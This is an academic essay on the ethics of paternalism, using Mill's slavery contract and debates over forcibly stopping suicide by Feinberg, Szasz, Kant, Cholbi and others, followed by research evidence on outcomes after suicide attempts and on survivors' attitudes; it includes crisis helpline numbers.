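Arneson thinks Feinberg's position is open to objections from both sides. Someone who took sovereignty more seriously could point out that a nation may base its policies on obvious falsehoods without giving its neighbours a right to invade. If personal sovereignty works the same way, it should protect careless choices too. A man who races his car in fog on an impulse may want to be a reckless person, so it is hard to call the choice alien to him. Stick (1988), reviewing *Harm to Self*, doubts the analogy between people and nations, because people depend on one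 another much more than nations do and the conduct of nations is hardly a moral ideal.

Hard paternalists object from the other side, using examples such as a law that makes hikers wear bright red in the hunting season. Feinberg defends such a law because some hikers would forget the danger and hunters would suffer if they shot someone by accident. He does not appeal to the good of hikers who knowingly take the risk. Arneson imagines a case in which every hiker knows the risk and carries insurance, and the hunters feel no regret. He still finds the law sensible, so he concludes that the hikers' own good is enough to justify it. He adds that paternalistic laws mostly help people who choose badly, and who tend to have worse lives already, so a ban on such laws favours those who choose well.

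Arneson's hardest case is a young man, Tom, who wants to die after a disappointment such as the end of a relationship. Arneson stipulates that Tom is not mentally ill or deceived, and that he knows he would get over it. Feinberg's view seems to imply that nobody may stop Tom by force. Arneson finds this unacceptable because he thinks people have a duty not to waste the opportunity that a life normally offers. Feinberg addressed such cases himself, and called a similar one the "litmus test for distinguishing the paternalist from the liberal".

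A friend who found Tom in this state could not know that the stipulations were true, so Feinberg's presumption would justify the friend in stopping him. Feinberg and Arneson therefore disagree only about what may happen after a careful inquiry has found the choice voluntary. The disagreement is still important, because Feinberg has to say at that point that Tom's good no longer counts as a reason for force.

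### A contract to become a slave

Mill notes that in England and most other countries he considered civilised, the law treated a contract to become a slave as void. He defends this in a few sentences, which contain roughly the following argument:

1. The reason for not interfering with a man's voluntary acts is regard for his liberty. His choosing something is evidence that he finds it desirable, or at least endurable.
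2. A man who sells himself into slavery gives up all use of his liberty after that single act.
3. From then on, his remaining a slave is no evidence that he finds slavery endurable, because he cannot leave.
4. So the reason for letting him dispose of his own life does not support letting him do this.

Mill concludes that freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". This is the best-known line in the passage, but probably not its best argument. Ten's objection is that people give up some freedom whenever they sign a contract, and often accept a net loss of it in return for money or comfort. The third step is more persuasive because it explains how slavery differs from a job. If an employee who could resign keeps coming to work, that is some evidence that she still finds the job bearable, but a slave's coming to work is no such evidence because he can't leave.

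Mill accepts that his reasons apply far beyond slavery. He thinks people should perhaps have some freedom to withdraw from any contract that doesn't concern money. He discusses the Prussian writer Wilhelm von Humboldt, who held that contracts for personal services should bind only for a limited time and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage simply by declaring the wish to. Mill largely agrees about the law, but he adds that someone who has encouraged another person to build a life around a promise has obligations that "may possibly be overruled, but cannot be ignored". Ross would have called these obligations prima facie duties.

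The law Mill defends only denies the slavery contract legal force. If the owner locks the slave in or beats him, he cannot use the contract as a defence against a charge of false imprisonment or assault. The law does not make signing the contract a crime or stop anyone from living as another person's slave in practice, as Feinberg notes, quoting John Hodson. At the bridge, by contrast, Mill allows a stranger to physically stop someone from crossing.

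### Why the contract is wrong

Dworkin thought the main reason to disallow the contract was to preserve the person's liberty to make future choices. He concluded that paternalism is justified only when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person concerned, a principle quoted in Sneddon's *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?* (2001). He thought this principle also supported seat belt laws, motorcycle helmet laws and adding fluoride to the water supply. In each case, a small restriction now keeps more options open later.

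Feinberg objects that this confuses freedom with autonomy. For him, a person's freedom depends on how many options are open and how many further options each one leads to. Autonomy is the right to decide, including the right to trade options for something else. He imagines someone dragged against his will from a police state into a liberal democracy. That person gains options, but the people who dragged him there violated his autonomy.

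Feinberg also argues that giving up sovereignty can be an exercise of it. If the Canadian parliament voted unanimously to join the United States, and other countries prevented this with threats, Canada could complain that they had violated its sovereignty, even if they were protecting its future independence. The American philosopher Robert Nozick accepted the same conclusion about individuals. He believed that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, according to *Inalienable rights and contracts* (2012).

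Few people want to follow Nozick, but Feinberg saw that if only paternalism can justify treating the contract as void, a liberal has to accept paternalism in at least this case or stop objecting to the contract. Ten suggests how Mill could avoid this choice. Suppose that after some years the slave's health is failing, he bitterly regrets the contract and he refuses to work. If the law then forces him to obey, it helps one person harm another who is now unwilling. Refusing to enforce the contract protects him from the owner, so it comes under the part of Mill's principle that deals with harm to others. Ten would let the law enforce a limited version that had to be renewed frequently.

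This explains why a lifelong servant who is content with his position is less troubling than one whom the police return to his master. But it makes the wrong of slavery depend on the slave's changing his mind. Sneddon thinks slavery would be wrong even if he never did, because it is unjust. Justice requires treating equals equally. A slave has the same capacity to plan and direct a life as his owner, and this capacity entitles each of them to do so. A man who sells himself tries to give up the entitlement while keeping the capacity it rests on. Sneddon adds that there is something deeply respectful about freeing a dying slave who has hardly any time left to use his freedom, and Dworkin's principle cannot easily explain why.

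Sneddon distinguishes shallow autonomy, the ability to make particular choices that one endorses, from deep autonomy, which involves reflecting on what is worth wanting and shaping a life accordingly. He thinks deep autonomy should prevail when the two conflict, so the state may refuse to recognise a contract in which someone sells themselves into slavery. One could object that people often give up entitlements without losing any capacity, as when they sell a house. Sneddon has to say that the right to direct one's own life is different because it rests on a capacity, but whether a person can waive such a right is exactly what he and Nozick disagree about.

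*Matters of life and death*, a set of lecture notes, describes a man who sells himself into slavery to free many others, and calls this heroic rather than wrong. Sneddon could agree that the man is admirable and still condemn a state that enforced the sale. The example is a greater problem for anyone who thinks the seller is mistaken about the value of his own freedom.

### Respecting autonomy and promoting it

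Dworkin and Feinberg disagree partly because people can care about autonomy in two ways. A person can respect it, by not overruling other people's choices, or promote it, by trying to increase it.

Suppose a woman decides to rent a room from her aunt, knowing that the aunt is domineering. Her brother is sure that the aunt will overrule her twice in the coming year, once by turning away a guest and once by cancelling her evening class. He can prevent both by secretly withdrawing her application. If he wants as few of her choices as possible to be overruled, and the three choices matter equally, he should withdraw it, since that overrules one choice instead of two. If he respects her autonomy, he should leave it alone, because where she lives is up to her and the aunt is responsible for what the aunt does.

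Fuchs (2001), in *Autonomy, slavery, and Mill's critique of paternalism*, reports that some critics think Mill abandoned utilitarianism for the view that personal autonomy is the greatest intrinsic good. But someone who holds that view can still be a consequentialist, who judges acts only by their outcomes. They can judge outcomes by what people want for their own lives, instead of by some outside measure of well-being, and ignore what others want for them. On this view, if the skier's whole family wants her to stop, their wishes add nothing to the case against skiing.

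However, a consequentialist of this kind adds up everyone's choices. Suppose two patients will die unless a nurse takes blood from a man who refuses to give it. Many people would say that respect for autonomy obviously forbids taking it. The consequentialist replies that the patients also have wishes about what happens to their bodies, and that there are two of them. She may still favour a strict rule against using people's bodies without consent, because officials who could break it would do a great deal of harm. But she justifies the rule by its results, so it protects the man only as long as those results are good.

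The reply shows that valuing autonomy does not by itself settle what the nurse should do. Someone who thinks she must leave the man alone must also hold that it is worse to overrule one person than to let an illness defeat the wishes of two. Feinberg's analogy with nations supplies such a claim, since a country may not invade one neighbour to prevent two other invasions. But a consequentialist will ask for a reason to accept it, and the analogy will probably not be enough.

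A version called freedom consequentialism measures outcomes by people's ability to understand and make the choices that belong to them. It aims to protect this ability, not to increase the number of options people have. A woman who spends the evening reading gives up other ways of spending it, but on this view she has lost nothing that matters morally, because the choice was hers to make.

Freedom consequentialists admit that they have trouble weighing freedoms over different things. Losing a toe takes away less freedom than losing one's life, but most comparisons are harder. If one person would lose the use of an arm and another would lose a kitchen tool, both lose control over something that belongs to them. The first loss is obviously worse, but the fact that both choices were free cannot explain why. One could say that some choices are more central to being a person, but this seems to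 bring in a value other than freedom. One could also ask which freedom someone would rather keep, but this relies on people's preferences, and two people may rank the same freedoms differently. A freedom consequentialist therefore needs more than the claim that freedom is what counts to settle whether a short loss of liberty is worse than a lasting loss of something else.

### From slavery to suicide

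Richard Doerflinger used the slavery contract to argue against assisted suicide. As Sneddon presents the argument, death ends freedom rather than expressing it, so anyone who values freedom should want to limit choices that destroy it. An opponent might say that a dead person, unlike a slave, is not living with less freedom. Doerflinger answers that people who defend a choice in the name of freedom cannot consistently prefer having no freedom to having a little.

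The argument is simple and doesn't depend on a Kantian claim about the worth of rational nature. But it assumes that valuing autonomy means wanting as much freedom as possible, which Feinberg denies. It also leaves out the most persuasive part of Mill's case, that the slave may be trapped for years in a condition he has come to hate.

Ten considers a related attempt to treat harm to oneself as harm to others. Donald Regan, who also defended a common measure of value, suggested that a motorcyclist who regrets, after an accident, having ridden without a helmet has become a different person in the relevant respect, so the earlier rider has harmed someone else. Ten replies that a fatal accident leaves no later self to be harmed, so the argument would permit interference to prevent lesser injuries but not to prevent death. Terry Kogan, who adopted Regan's position, accepted that it could not justify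 intervention in suicide. One might appeal instead to the future person who would have had a worthwhile life. *Matters of life and death* objects that this treats present and future selves as distinct people, and that it would also seem to make most contraception wrong.

Sneddon rejects Doerflinger's comparison for another reason. A slave keeps the capacity for self-rule but is denied the right to use it, while death ends both. He concludes that suicide can be consistent with self-rule, though he accepts that people can choose it for very bad reasons. He still has reason to support stopping someone whose wish to die in a crisis conflicts with what that person values on reflection, because his own rule puts deep autonomy before a particular choice.

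The argument from future choices may also forbid too much. A firefighter risks losing every later choice, so Dworkin's principle seems to be a reason against letting her take the job. A nun who takes a lifelong vow intends to close off most other ways of living. A patient who refuses life-saving treatment may lose all later choices. Most people who would void the slavery contract do not want to overrule all three of these decisions.

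Doerflinger could limit the argument to choices that end freedom completely and permanently, which is how Ten thinks slavery differs from other contracts. The firefighter may then do her job, because she only runs a risk, and the nun may take her vow as long as the law lets her leave. But the limited argument would still justify forcing life-saving treatment on a patient who refuses it. Anyone who thinks an informed adult may refuse such treatment cannot also hold that the loss of all later choices is always enough to justify force. They would need some further difference between refusing treatment and suicide to justify force only against suicide.

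The bridge offers a more modest case for intervening. *Matters of life and death* describes Suzie, who wants to die with her dying husband but would recover from her grief. It suggests that others may temporarily infringe her autonomy to preserve her future autonomy, though it also holds that a person can waive the right to life. Feinberg would also allow others to stop her, but in order to find out whether the choice was really hers. His reason would justify restraint only until an inquiry established that her choice was voluntary. The aim of preserving future autonomy could justify keeping her in a locked ward for months, because decades of later choices would still outweigh the ones she lost there.

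## Stopping a person from suicide: the arguments

At any hour, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland. People elsewhere can call their emergency number or a local crisis line.

Suppose a stranger finds an adult who is about to end their own life. The stranger has no time to talk first but can hold the person back for a few minutes until help arrives. The stranger does not know whether the person is ill, drunk, in shock or thinking clearly.

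Hardly anyone objects to pleading with a suicidal person or urging them to see a counsellor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suicide* explains that such appeals engage the person's reason instead of overriding it. Physical restraint, deception and confinement need a justification. Feinberg would let the stranger hold on to the person to find out whether the choice is voluntary. Some philosophers would forbid even that, while others would allow it for reasons that might justify restraint for much longer than a few minutes.

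### Szasz's refusal of coercion

The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz (1920–2012) spent much of his life campaigning against involuntary psychiatric treatment. In *Self-Ownership or Suicide Prevention?* (2004), an article for the Foundation for Economic Education, he argued that people own themselves, so the state has no right to prevent suicide by force. He also compared psychiatric confinement to preventive detention. He argued that a free society does not lock people up because they might commit a crime, so it is outrageous to lock them up because they might attempt suicide, which is not even a crime. This second argument is better because it does not depend on thinking of a human life as property.

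Szasz believed that psychiatrists avoided the issue by treating suicide as a disease. In *Suicide as a Moral Issue* (1999), he insisted that suicide is something a person does, not something that happens to them. Twelve practising psychiatrists interviewed for *Skepticism towards the Swedish vision zero for suicide* raise a similar difficulty. They complain that a national goal of zero suicides implies two incompatible things about patients. If every suicide is a failure of healthcare, patients are less responsible for themselves than other people are. But the goal also assumes that patients can choose differently if psychiatrists act correctly, which makes them more responsible. *Suicide Risk Assessments* likewise argues that when a society attributes suicide to mental illness, it substitutes rules about treating the unwell for an ethical question it should have faced.

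Szasz had no objection to persuading someone against suicide, but he would apparently forbid a stranger to hold the person back. In *The Ethics of Suicide*, he held that everyone who might intervene must respect the choice, and that preventing suicide by force or fraud treats people as infants. However, Pianalto, reviewing Szasz's book *Fatal Freedom*, quotes him as saying that the right to suicide means only that "agents of the State" may not interfere, which would not apply to a stranger.

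Szasz worried that psychiatrists call an intention abnormal when society disapproves of it. Adshead, in *Commentary on Szasz* (2003), answers with the example of Jim, a man with diabetes whose blood sugar has dropped. Jim is confused and agitated, and intends to hit his wife. He does not normally do this, so the intention is abnormal for him, whatever society thinks, and someone who stops him can reasonably say that it was not really his. A wish to die may be like this. It can pass quickly, and acting on it is irrevocable. However, Adshead admits that psychiatry knows little about how illness affects complex beliefs, such as the belief that nobody would miss you. Finding out whether the wish is the person's own can therefore take a long time.

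Self-ownership does not settle the matter either. A friend may grab a man's wrist to stop him from burning his own lottery ticket before he has checked the numbers. Battin (1983) reports in *Suicide and Ethical Theory* that the philosopher Jan Narveson accepts self-ownership and still thinks people should generally be disposed to prevent suicides, because most are probably mistakes. The comparison with preventive detention is harder to answer, but it applies to people whom psychiatrists confine because of a prediction, and the stranger is not predicting anything.

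### Kant and the subject of morality

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) opposed suicide because it destroys a person's own rational will. In a passage reprinted in The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's *Immanuel Kant*, he argues that someone who destroys "the subject of morality" in himself removes morality from the world as far as he can. He concludes that, because morality is an end in itself, nobody may do this for some other purpose.

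The philosopher Michael Cholbi makes the best case for this argument in *Dignity and Assisted Dying*. Kant distinguished things that have a price from things that have dignity. People may exchange a watch for something of equal value because it has only a price. Nothing is equal in value to a thing with dignity, and Kant thought the capacity to choose and act for reasons has dignity. He thought happiness has only a price. So a person who dies to avoid unhappiness gives up something with dignity for something with only a price. This fits well with a common idea about autonomy, that people may make their own choices about their welfare because they are rational agents. If so, it would be strange for that permission to include destroying the rational agency it depends on.

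An article in Philosophy Now objects that the duties people have while they are alive do not include a duty to stay alive. If a man in Melbourne has a heart attack while visiting his neighbour, the neighbour must call a doctor, but that does not mean the neighbour had a duty to live in Melbourne. This is a good objection to Kant's claim that suicide is wrong because it removes the condition of all other duties. It is less effective against the argument from dignity, which says that people must not trade away the capacity for reason itself.

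Even if Kant was right, his argument doesn't justify the stranger's intervention. He distinguished duties of right, such as the duty not to steal, from duties of virtue. Others may enforce only duties of right. Cholbi points out that Kant made self-preservation a duty of virtue, because a person fulfils it only by staying alive for the right reason. The stranger can keep someone alive by force but can't make them adopt that reason. Kant's claim is therefore about what people owe themselves, and the permission to hold someone back must come from a different argument.

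The same is true of a gentler Kantian view that Battin attributes to Thomas Hill. Hill modifies Kant's principle to exclude cases where gross and irremediable suffering makes life as a rational agent impossible or intolerable. In other cases, he thinks people do best to regard their lives as authors regard a story whose plot and values they are still creating, rather than as consumers adding up the pleasures and pains to come. Hearing this from a friend might help someone in despair. But it is an ideal for one's own life, and people do not usually have a right to force others to live up to an ideal.

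### Harm to other people

Gavin Fairbairn tries to justify intervention by the harm that a suicide does to others. He thinks the best justification is self-defence, since the people who intervene may be protecting themselves. He considers protecting third parties only a slightly weaker reason. If his argument works, a stranger who holds someone back from suicide does not need to appeal to paternalism, and even Mill's harm principle might allow the intervention.

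Suicide harms the people left behind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their grief, anger and loneliness, and the guilt of those who believe they should have foreseen or prevented the death. It adds that some of this suffering may come from the stigma attached to suicide. It would be circular to argue from that part of the suffering that suicide is wrong, because that suffering depends on the belief that it is wrong.

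A more basic problem is that harm to others justifies force only sometimes, as Mill accepted. A man may be devastated when his wife leaves him, but he has no right to lock her in the house. Adshead notes that suicide may harm other people without wronging them. Fairbairn could reply that death is final, or that the person may not really want it. These are good reasons to intervene, but they concern the person at risk and not the family. They therefore give the stranger no less reason to help someone who has no family.

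### Comparing the lives a person could have

The American philosopher Richard Brandt began with the interests of the suicidal person. He thought that someone considering suicide is choosing between possible future lives, one of which ends soon and the others later. On this comparison, doctors who save a patient's life benefit the patient by making a longer and better life possible. Brandt therefore rejected some philosophers' argument that suicide cannot be rational because nobody knows what being dead is like and so nobody can compare it with being alive.

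Brandt held that the rational choice is the one a person would make if they used all the available information as well as possible and took account of all their desires, including those they do not have yet. He wrote that "the preferences of tomorrow are just as legitimately taken into account" as those of today. A student who has just failed a course may want nothing tonight except for the shame to stop. On Brandt's view, her rational choice also takes account of what she may want in a year, such as to finish a degree in another subject, see her sister's baby or sleep late on Sundays.

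Depression interferes with this comparison. Brandt thought it makes people worse at judging probabilities and makes them focus on present suffering, so that future goods seem to count for almost nothing. A depressed person may be certain that things will never improve, and the depression may be causing that certainty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against concluding from this that every depressed person is irrational. Most people with depression do not become suicidal, and having a mental illness does not by itself make a person unable to decide. Some of a depressed person's bleak beliefs may also be accurate. A man who feels isolated may see nobody all week, although other people can often change that.

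Brandt's account explains how a choice to die can be irrational, but people are normally free to make irrational choices. For example, nobody may restrain a man who is about to marry someone he met last week. The account also doesn't explain why this kind of irrationality permits a stranger to use force when so many other kinds do not.

### Choosing a rule in advance

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher asks what rule people would choose if they considered only their own interests but did not know who they would turn out to be. He borrows this "veil of ignorance" from Rawls, who used it to choose principles of justice. A person behind the veil may turn out to be someone whose wish to die arises in a crisis and goes against everything they have wanted for years, or someone whose wish to die is settled and fits their lasting preferences.

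Everyone behind the veil therefore faces two risks. Other people might fail to stop them from acting against their own lasting preferences, or might detain and treat them when the act fits those preferences. Birnbacher thinks they would choose a "restricted paternalism" that keeps both risks low. It has three practical rules:

- people must prevent an imminent suicide by anyone they do not know intimately;
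- nobody may use compulsion pre-emptively, before a suicide is imminent;
- any detention must have a time limit.

The first rule requires the stranger to act, rather than just permitting it. Rolf Sartorius, a libertarian whose view Battin summarizes, thinks rescuing someone from suicide is generous but never a duty. Birnbacher's second rule forbids confining people based only on a prediction, which is much of what Szasz wanted.

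Reducing one of Birnbacher's risks usually increases the other. A longer detention is more likely to save someone who would recover, but it also imposes more on someone whose wish to die is settled. People behind the veil have to decide how many days of unwanted confinement they would accept to avoid a small chance of an unwanted death, and they can't work that out from self-interest alone. Someone who was once locked up unjustly might give a very different answer from someone who has lived through a suicidal crisis. Birnbacher's rules are sensible, but the veil supports having a time limit more than it supports any particular one.

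It is also unclear what an imaginary agreement behind a veil of ignorance can justify, since the person whom the stranger holds back never agreed to anything.

### Cholbi's Kantian paternalism

Cholbi, in *Kantian paternalism and suicide intervention* (2013), tries to justify intervention to the person as they actually are. He does not appeal to what they would have agreed to, or to what some wiser future self will say. His view depends on the idea of a conception of the good, meaning the central aims, commitments and concerns that a person takes to give their life meaning. He thinks others may interfere with a person's liberty for that person's own sake, without actual consent, only if two conditions hold:

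1. The person's choice results from distorted reasoning, and acting on it would leave their own rationally chosen ends less fully realized than they would otherwise be.
2. The interference has a reasonable chance of preventing this.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since interference also has drawbacks. People value running their own lives, and may reasonably prefer to do somewhat worse by their own standards than to have others keep correcting them. The ends at stake must also be important. Nobody may take a man's wallet until noon to stop him from buying a coffee, even if buying it means he can't afford the lunch he would prefer.

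Cholbi is neutral about what goals people should have. In his view, a person who lives to count blades of grass is no more open to interference than one who lives to save the rainforests. Outsiders may know better than someone how to reach that person's goals, but they should not choose the goals. He therefore rejects the idea that a wish to die is rational only if the person has a hopeless medical condition or their neighbours would understand the wish. Whether to intervene depends instead on the state of the person's reasoning.

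The word "distorted" in the first condition excludes ordinary mistakes. Suppose a woman whose great ambition is to run a bakery signs a lease that will ruin her. If she read the terms, was in good health and misjudged how much bread she could sell, she made a mistake. If she signed during a manic episode, convinced that crowds would queue from the first morning, the illness distorted her reasoning. Cholbi would let others stop her only in the second case. A person who makes a mistake is still exercising her own power to choose, whereas a distortion bypasses that power. People also make so many mistakes that correcting them all by force would leave hardly any room for autonomy.

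The distinction is reasonably clear in the bakery cases but not in every case. Cholbi admits that he does not know how to classify weakness of will. If a man knows he will lose his job if he has another drink and has it anyway, one could say that he failed to keep the facts in mind or that his ability to act on them was impaired. Even when there is a clear answer, an onlooker often cannot tell a mistake from a distortion.

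Cholbi thinks this uncertainty justifies only a warning at Mill's bridge, but he allows more intervention in suicide for two reasons. The first is that, by most accounts, between 70 and 95 percent of suicidal people have a mental illness, and such illnesses often distort reasoning in the way Brandt described. He is cautious about the figure, partly because suicidal thoughts are among the criteria for diagnosing some of these illnesses, which makes the link somewhat circular. The second reason is that the harm of suicide is imminent and irreversible, and it defeats whatever ends a person has. Overeating may also result from distorted reasoning and frustrate people's aims, but its harms develop slowly and people can often reverse them.

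He concludes that people have a defeasible permission to intervene, meaning they may do so unless they have good evidence that the person's reasoning is not distorted. The stranger has no such evidence and may therefore hold the person back. This seems right, but the permission depends on what is true of most suicidal people, so it will sometimes allow force against someone who was reasoning clearly.

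### A person with no conception of the good

Many suicidal people are what Cholbi calls pessimists. They still care about things, such as their children or their work, but believe they will never get what they hope for. That belief may be false, and if depression produced it, under Cholbi's theory others may intervene for the sake of what the person cares about. Cholbi then describes a case that his theory cannot handle.

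Other suicidal people no longer seem to care about anything. Cholbi calls this suicidal nihilism and gives the example of Maria von Herbert, who wrote to Kant in 1793 that she felt a vast emptiness and that nothing attracted her. Her complaint was that she no longer had any aims, rather than that she had aims she could not reach.

This is a problem because the theory permits force only to help people achieve their own ends, and someone without ends cannot pursue them badly. A rescuer who answers that life is precious whether or not this person thinks so is relying on a conception of the good, which Cholbi calls "pro-vitalist", that the person does not share. Intervening on that basis imposes a value, and the theory's main claim was that it never does this. Cholbi finds it puzzling that his theory leaves out the people who might benefit most from intervention. He thinks the only remaining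 reasons to intervene are not paternalistic, such as a moral duty that requires the person to live, or other people's wish that they should.

One could try to rescue the theory by reconsidering what it protects. Cholbi says people have the power to form a conception of the good and the power to find effective means to it. A doctor who treats a nihilistic patient could claim to be restoring the first power without telling the patient what to value once it returns. Valuing this power assumes much less than valuing life as precious, and most people would accept it, but the patient does not currently hold this value. The theory would also now promote autonomy as well as respect it.

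Donald Regan gives up neutrality openly. According to Battin, he thinks that neither utilitarians nor modern Kantians can explain why most people ought to go on living, because neither can say what a person should do with a life. He takes his own answer from Moore: certain kinds of knowledge and certain relationships with other people are good, and people ought to pursue them. He can therefore explain what a person who wants nothing is missing. The drawback is that he could say the same to a person who has clear aims but no interest in such knowledge or relationships.

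Observers can also easily overestimate how often a person has lost every end. Someone who feels nothing for her friends this month may still be committed to them. If commitments can outlast feelings, depression has cut some apparent nihilists off from what they still value. Cholbi's objection to reviving a past self would not apply to them, because they still have those commitments. In any case, the stranger cannot tell nihilism from pessimism in a few seconds, so the defeasible permission to intervene still covers the first few minutes. The problem arises later, for whoever has to decide whether to keep the person in hospital.

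### How long a delay can irreversibility justify?

Nearly all defences of intervention rely on an asymmetry between two possible mistakes. A stranger who holds back someone who was thinking clearly takes a little of that person's time, while a stranger who does nothing when the person was confused lets them die, which can't be undone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "err on the side of life" approach. Maar (2022), in *'É para o seu próprio bem'* ("It's for your own good"), uses related considerations to defend brief and limited interventions even when the choice is autonomous. He points out that suicidal people are often ambivalent, and that an attempt can be a cry for help.

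The asymmetry is very persuasive for a few minutes, but it does not contain a time limit. Let p be the chance that a person would want to live if they were thinking clearly. Suppose that letting such a person die is 1,000 times as bad as detaining someone else for a day against their settled will, and that each further day is as bad as the first. Detention for n days is then worth the risk when

p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × n.

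For one day of confinement, p has to be only about 0.1 percent, compared with about 3 percent for thirty days and about 27 percent for a year. The figure of 1,000 is invented, and people who dread confinement will choose a lower one. But for someone who thinks death is infinitely worse than confinement, the smallest chance of a mistake would justify confining a person for life.

Judging the delay one day at a time does not help. Each morning, the doctors could correctly say that one more day is short and that death is permanent, but these short delays might add up to years. Maar's article also considers short, repeated interventions, which raise the same difficulty because stopping a person often enough in effect takes the decision away from them.

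If the reason for holding a person is uncertainty about their state of mind, it supports a delay only while there is a real prospect of learning more, which is probably hours or days, not months. Those holding the person may learn a great deal on the first night and usually learn less on later ones. Alcohol wears off, the person sleeps, and someone who knows them well may arrive. A doctor can find out whether they are ill and what has happened to them.

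If the doctors find that an illness is distorting the person's reasoning, the impairment and the chance of treating it may then give them grounds to continue. A fixed time limit like Birnbacher's is still useful, because people who fear making a fatal mistake will always be tempted to look a little longer.

A delay is also not always as easy to undo as people who make this argument assume. In *The Medicalization of Suicide* (2010), Szasz quotes a psychology student who had told her parents that she was suicidal. Police handcuffed her and took her to a psychiatric centre, where she waited for many hours. A psychiatrist spoke to her for about ten minutes and committed her to a ward. The hospital released her five days after she arrived, and she wrote that she was more depressed than before. One account cannot show how common this is, and Szasz chose it because it supported him. But it shows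 that the harm a delay does depends heavily on how people carry it out.

### What the stranger and the hospital owe afterwards

The first obligation to the person arises during the intervention. A stranger who intervenes should use no more force than it takes to keep the person safe, and police should not handcuff someone who is willing to walk with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the degree of coercion should be proportional to how serious the person's intention to die appears to be.

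The people who take over from the stranger owe the person an explanation of why they were stopped, what will happen next and how long it may last, and they should listen to the person's response. If the need to find out about the person's state of mind justified the delay, they also owe a proper inquiry, and ten minutes after many hours of waiting hardly counts as one. They owe care as well, since it would be strange to stop someone because their life might go better and then send them home alone with the same troubles.

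Some would say that if the outcome is good, nothing more is owed to the person. *Should paramedics ever accept patients' refusal of treatment or further assessment?* recommends that paramedics ask whether the patient will later look back and be glad, and describes a patient who was grateful that they had put pressure on her. This question is helpful in an emergency, but paramedics have to act before they know the answer, and gratitude may be partly a result of the treatment. For Cholbi, later agreement does not justify an intervention. At most, it would be evidence that the intervention served ends the person already had.

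The stranger owes the person an explanation and care, but this does not show that the stranger did wrong. A confused person is entitled to both, just as a clear-headed one is, and may need them more. If the stranger owes them whether or not the person's choice was autonomous, then owing them is not evidence that the stranger overrode an autonomous choice.

Compensation is a harder case. Sartorius thinks society owes it to people who unjustly lose their freedom to suicide prevention, meaning those whom psychiatrists confine because they predict suicide, but who would not have died without confinement. A similar debt might arise if the stranger held back someone who turned out to be thinking clearly. But, as Sayre-McCord allows, people can owe compensation without having acted wrongly. If firefighters smell smoke and break down the door of a flat, and the smoke turns out to come from a neighbour's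 barbecue, they did the right thing, but the city should still pay for the door.

The tenant had a claim to an intact door, and the firefighters justifiably overrode it. The clear-headed person probably had a similar claim against the stranger. Szasz would say that the stranger violated it, while Feinberg would say that nobody has a claim against a short check when so much is at stake. The firefighters' case suggests a position between these, on which the stranger acted rightly but still owes the person an acknowledgement that the decision was theirs, which would be a moral remainder. The stranger's defence is that they did not know the person's state of mind. A hospital cannot use that defence if it keeps holding the person after an inquiry has found no impairment, or if it never makes a serious inquiry.

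## Stopping a person from suicide: the evidence

Arguments for stopping a person from suicide usually depend on facts about suicidal people. Brandt and Cholbi both think a wish to die often comes from distorted thinking, which may pass. Confining someone who has not made an attempt also requires doctors to know who is in danger and be able to help them. So it matters whether the wish lasts, whether anyone can predict who will act on it, and whether intervening helps.

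Good evidence can defeat a particular justification for intervening. If a hospital confines people to keep them alive, and confinement doesn't make them more likely to survive, the hospital needs another reason to confine them or should stop doing so. The evidence would not settle the philosophical dispute, however. Feinberg and Arneson could agree on all the data and still disagree about Tom, because Arneson stipulated that Tom knows he would recover.

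Some of these figures may be distressing. Support is available at any hour on 988 in the United States and Canada and on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland.

### How many people later die by suicide

Nine out of ten people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide, according to *Attempters' Longterm Survival* from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The figure comes from Owens's 2002 review of 90 studies, which followed people who received medical care after an attempt. About 7 percent eventually died by suicide and 23 percent made another, nonfatal attempt. Harvard puts the share who made no further attempt at 70 percent.

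Later research has found broadly similar results. Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell (2014), in *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition*, reviewed 177 papers and estimated that 1.6 percent of patients died by suicide within a year, 3.9 percent within five years and 4.2 percent within ten. The patients included people who had harmed themselves without wanting to die, which probably lowers the figures. Suominen, Isometsä and colleagues (2004) followed 224 Finnish patients for twelve years after an attempt, and 8 percent died by suicide. The highest figure on the Harvard page is 13 percent, from another Finnish study that lasted 37 years.

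These are small minorities, but Carroll and colleagues also note that the suicide rate among people who have harmed themselves is up to 100 times that of the general population. An attempt is therefore a very serious warning, even though most people who make one do not die by suicide.

The stranger in the earlier example stops someone before they are hurt. In a 1978 study, Richard Seiden followed up on 515 people who had been stopped in this way. After an average of 26 years, 94 percent were still alive or had died of natural causes, so at most 6 percent had died by suicide.

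Seiden's result refutes the belief that a person who is stopped will die by suicide later anyway. It does not show that all 515 people were glad to have been stopped, or that the wish to die never came back. Some of them presumably got help afterwards, and we cannot separate the effect of that help from the effect of being stopped.

### Whether survivors are glad

*Suicide Attempters' Reaction to Survival as a Risk Factor for Eventual Suicide* (Henriques, Brown and colleagues, 2005) analysed interviews with 393 patients admitted to a Philadelphia hospital after a suicide attempt between 1970 and 1975. Of these, 35.6 percent regretted the attempt and were glad to be alive, 42.7 percent were ambivalent, and 21.6 percent wished they had died. This study is usually the basis for the common claim that most survivors regret the attempt, although its results were more mixed.

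This study does not show that more than half of survivors regret the attempt. Tarasenko-Struc's *Do Suicide Attempters Have a Right Not to Be Stabilized in an Emergency?* reports that about 78.3 percent of survivors had no "all-in regret" about surviving, which combines those who were glad with those who were ambivalent. This figure is accurate but easy to misread, since grouping the ambivalent with those who regretted surviving would show that 64 percent were not simply glad.

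Over the next five to ten years, 8 of the 85 patients who had wished they were dead died by suicide, compared with 12 of the other 308. The first group was at much greater risk, but about nine in ten of them are not known to have died by suicide, so what a person says in the first days after an attempt is a poor guide to how their life will go.

The interviews usually took place within two days of admission, so some patients may not have had time to change their minds, and others may have said they were glad because they wanted to go home. Results also vary between samples. *Ambivalence model of suicidality [ABS-model]* (2024) reports that 14 to 22 percent of survivors regret having survived. In *Identifying Distinguishable Clinical Profiles Between Single Suicide Attempters and Re-Attempters* (2021), most patients felt positive about surviving, especially those who had made only one attempt.

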